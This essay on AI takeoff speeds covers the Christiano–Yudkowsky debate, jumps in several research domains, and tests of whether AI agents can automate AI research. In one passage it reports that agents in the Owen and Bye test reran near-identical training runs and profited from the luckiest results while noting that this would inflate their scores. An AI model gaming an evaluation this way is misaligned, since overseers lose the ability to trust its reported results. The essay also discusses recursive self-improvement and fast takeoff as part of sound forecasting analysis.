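AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* extends the argument to thresholds. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.) Suppose guns now fire bullets at 100 metres a second and would be a hundred times more useful at just over 500. Manufacturers would then spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the speed of guns might jump without a jump in what buyers get per dollar. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they were a huge leap in explosive power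 per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar. AI Impacts presents this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well history supports it.

Christiano makes a similar reply to Yudkowsky's favourite example from biology. Relatively little evolution separates chimpanzee brains from human brains, yet only humans build spaceships. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for ability in science or technology, so a small change could improve that ability a lot. Companies will select AI systems for usefulness from the start, which should leave fewer small changes that bring large gains.

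### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky doubts that investors reliably find the right idea early. Financial markets have many more participants than AI research, but they still react late to news that some observers already know. He also rejects the assumption that general AI will come from the most profitable research.

In 2021 Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames. By one estimate, an earlier DeepMind program would have needed about four times as many to do as well. Christiano replied that few people were working on this problem, and roughly estimated that the two previous years had brought fourfold and twofold improvements. Yudkowsky answered that the work leading to general AI might be equally neglected until shortly before it succeeds. Christiano agreed that his view depends on this not happening.

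Yudkowsky also argues that smooth progress can have abrupt effects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Hardly anyone notices when it goes from 5 to 15, but it transforms society when it goes from 66 to 200. In hindsight, both years would fit the same perfectly regular curve.

### What the investment histories show

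If Christiano is right, jumps should be smaller in domains that had already attracted more effort. Go, translation and protein structure offer a rough test, and hurricane forecasting is a useful fourth case because governments had supported it for decades.

| Domain | Main earlier effort | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Go, AlphaGo, 2016 | Individuals, pairs and university groups | 3 to 4 |
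| Translation, 2016 | Large companies and universities | About 2 |
| Protein structure, AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Academic groups, in a contest held since 1994 | 5 to 7 |
| Hurricane forecasts, DeepMind | National and international weather services | Just under 10 |

Go and translation fit the prediction. Google had worked on translation for over a decade when neural networks took over, and it built one of the leading neural systems itself, so the new method had little time to get far ahead of the old one.

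The other two cases fit badly. Protein structure prediction had a prestigious contest and many capable research groups, yet its jump was larger than AlphaGo's. Hurricane forecasting had the most expensive infrastructure of the four cases and the largest jump, although that jump was measured on past storms and the lead in live use was smaller at first.

Christiano could reply that weather services had spent their money on physical simulation, and that few academic laboratories could match DeepMind's engineering team. Both points are fair, but they change the prediction to a weaker one, that effort in a domain prevents a jump only if enough of it goes into the method that eventually wins. Yudkowsky's worry is exactly that a rich field may fund the wrong one.

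Recent language models support Christiano's view better. They have attracted far more investment than any of these four domains had, and the first reasoning models were less than half a year ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's index. The rate of improvement then rose sharply, which is consistent with fast progress but not with a single large jump.

Four domains with different measures cannot settle the question. A better test would compare yearly spending with the size of the next jump in a large sample of fields. Issawiki also suggests finding out how many designs DeepMind tried before AlphaGo and how good the second best was. If several rejected designs were nearly as strong, progress was smoother than it looked from outside.

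### When a jump should count for more

AI Impacts treats the success of AlphaZero, which learned several games, as possible evidence for sudden progress, on two conditions. Recent AI progress must have included at least one substantial discontinuity, and people must already have been trying to improve the measure in question. The second condition excludes measures that rose sharply only because nobody had cared about them before.

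BERT's result on SWAG fails the second condition because the test was only two months old. AlphaZero's record at playing several games with one system may fail it too. Competitions in general game playing had existed for years, but few teams had tried to reach championship strength at chess, shogi and Go with a single program.

Protein structure prediction, hurricane forecasting and Go all meet the second condition, because researchers had worked on those measures for years. Only Go might also meet the first, and only on Christiano's estimate of about ten years for AlphaGo Zero. If Go did meet both, AI Impacts would consider a discontinuity around AGI more likely, partly because the case would suggest that the popular expectation of sudden AI progress has some basis. But a single borderline case in a board game with little money in it is a weak reason to change one's view by much.

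### New versions of the argument

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, made a new argument for fast takeoff in "Foom and Doom" (2025). He expects general AI to come from a method that nobody has yet developed, not from language models. He also expects the method to be simple at its core, so that little research would separate its first unimpressive results from superintelligence. If so, the billions now being spent on language models would be like the money spent on physical weather simulation, and would do little to smooth the transition.

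The history of general-purpose methods gives some reason to doubt such a short interval. Random playouts and convolutional networks each took more than a decade to outperform rival methods. Slow computers caused part of that delay, however, and a method invented now would start with much better ones. It would also have to compete with language models that keep improving, which would delay its first success but could make the change more abrupt.

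The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, used Go as an example in its essay "The Problem" (2025), and the example drew objections. Go programs improved rapidly, but one account, in which they went almost instantly from useless training partners to opponents far beyond any human, ignores the programs that played at the level of strong amateurs. The program Zen was stronger than most hobbyists by 2011. After beating the European champion, AlphaGo needed another five months before it played Lee Sedol, and it still lost one game to him.

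The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to spread slowly even if its abilities improve quickly, because organisations take decades to change how they work. Breast screening supports their view, since health services are still running large trials ten years after the first promising neural networks. Yudkowsky also expects slow adoption, but he concludes from it only that the economy is a poor source of warning.

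### AI research as a lagging domain

A catch-up would matter most in AI research itself. If AI systems could do all of this research, they could build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. People still lead the field, so there is no hand-built program to overtake, but AI systems could still be much worse at AI research than existing methods would allow.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 GPU hours to choose an idea, program it, test it and improve it without internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15 percent after correcting for the fact that its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement.

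Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results, although they wrote in their notes that this would inflate their scores. Two newer models also failed to fully solve the task, even though their training data probably included the human method, so the lack of a good idea was not the only obstacle. Because the test covers a single invention, it is stronger evidence of serious weaknesses in the agents than of the claim that they could do only 15 percent of a researcher's job.

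*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar finding from two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computation, and did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

The weakness seems to be mostly in judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, added tasks that require judgement to its tests in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some abilities, but METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. Developers can use quick checks to train models in programming and mathematics, but they have no such check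 for choosing a good research question.

Yet AI already seems to be speeding up research at one leading laboratory, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal evidence from the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

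Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much algorithmic progress would have to speed up to double the overall rate of AI progress. AI improves through more training computation and better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, it has to rise 2.5-fold. Cotra allows a range of two- to threefold.

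She then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computation for experiments:

algorithmic progress ∝ √labour × √computation

If labour and computation contribute equally to progress, doubling progress with the same computation takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra settles on roughly tenfold, because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. Cotra's figure depends heavily on the equal split, which is a simplifying assumption.

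These findings are compatible with the failures in Owen and Bye's test, because an assistant can save researchers a lot of time without being able to replace them. AI research now resembles a hybrid system in which AI does most of the programming and experiments while people supply much of the judgement. The Decoder reports Anthropic's stronger claim that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. Even a few such decisions could matter a lot if they determine what all the agents work on.

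A hybrid like this could still produce a jump. Suppose AI makes nine tenths of research labour almost instant and leaves one tenth to people. Labour then speeds up at most tenfold. If AI learned to do the last tenth ten times faster than people, the total speedup would rise to a hundredfold. By Cotra's formula, algorithmic progress would go from about 3.2 to 10 times its original rate. Closing one gap in AI's abilities could therefore roughly triple the pace of research, though slow experiments would prevent a larger increase.

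AI Impacts answers a similar argument about uneven skills by pointing out that people can usually fill the gaps in the meantime, so much of the benefit comes early. The doubling at Anthropic fits both that answer and Christiano's expectation that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is good at it.

It is uncertain whether judgement in research is lagging or just difficult, as was also uncertain for Go in 2001. Neglect is an unlikely explanation, because the leading laboratories are working hard to automate research. By Christiano's argument, the remaining improvements should therefore come in many steps. Those steps could still follow one another very quickly, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of the compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. If world output began doubling within a single year before about 2030, there would hardly be time for a complete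 four-year doubling first, so takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test even without a discontinuity in AI's abilities.
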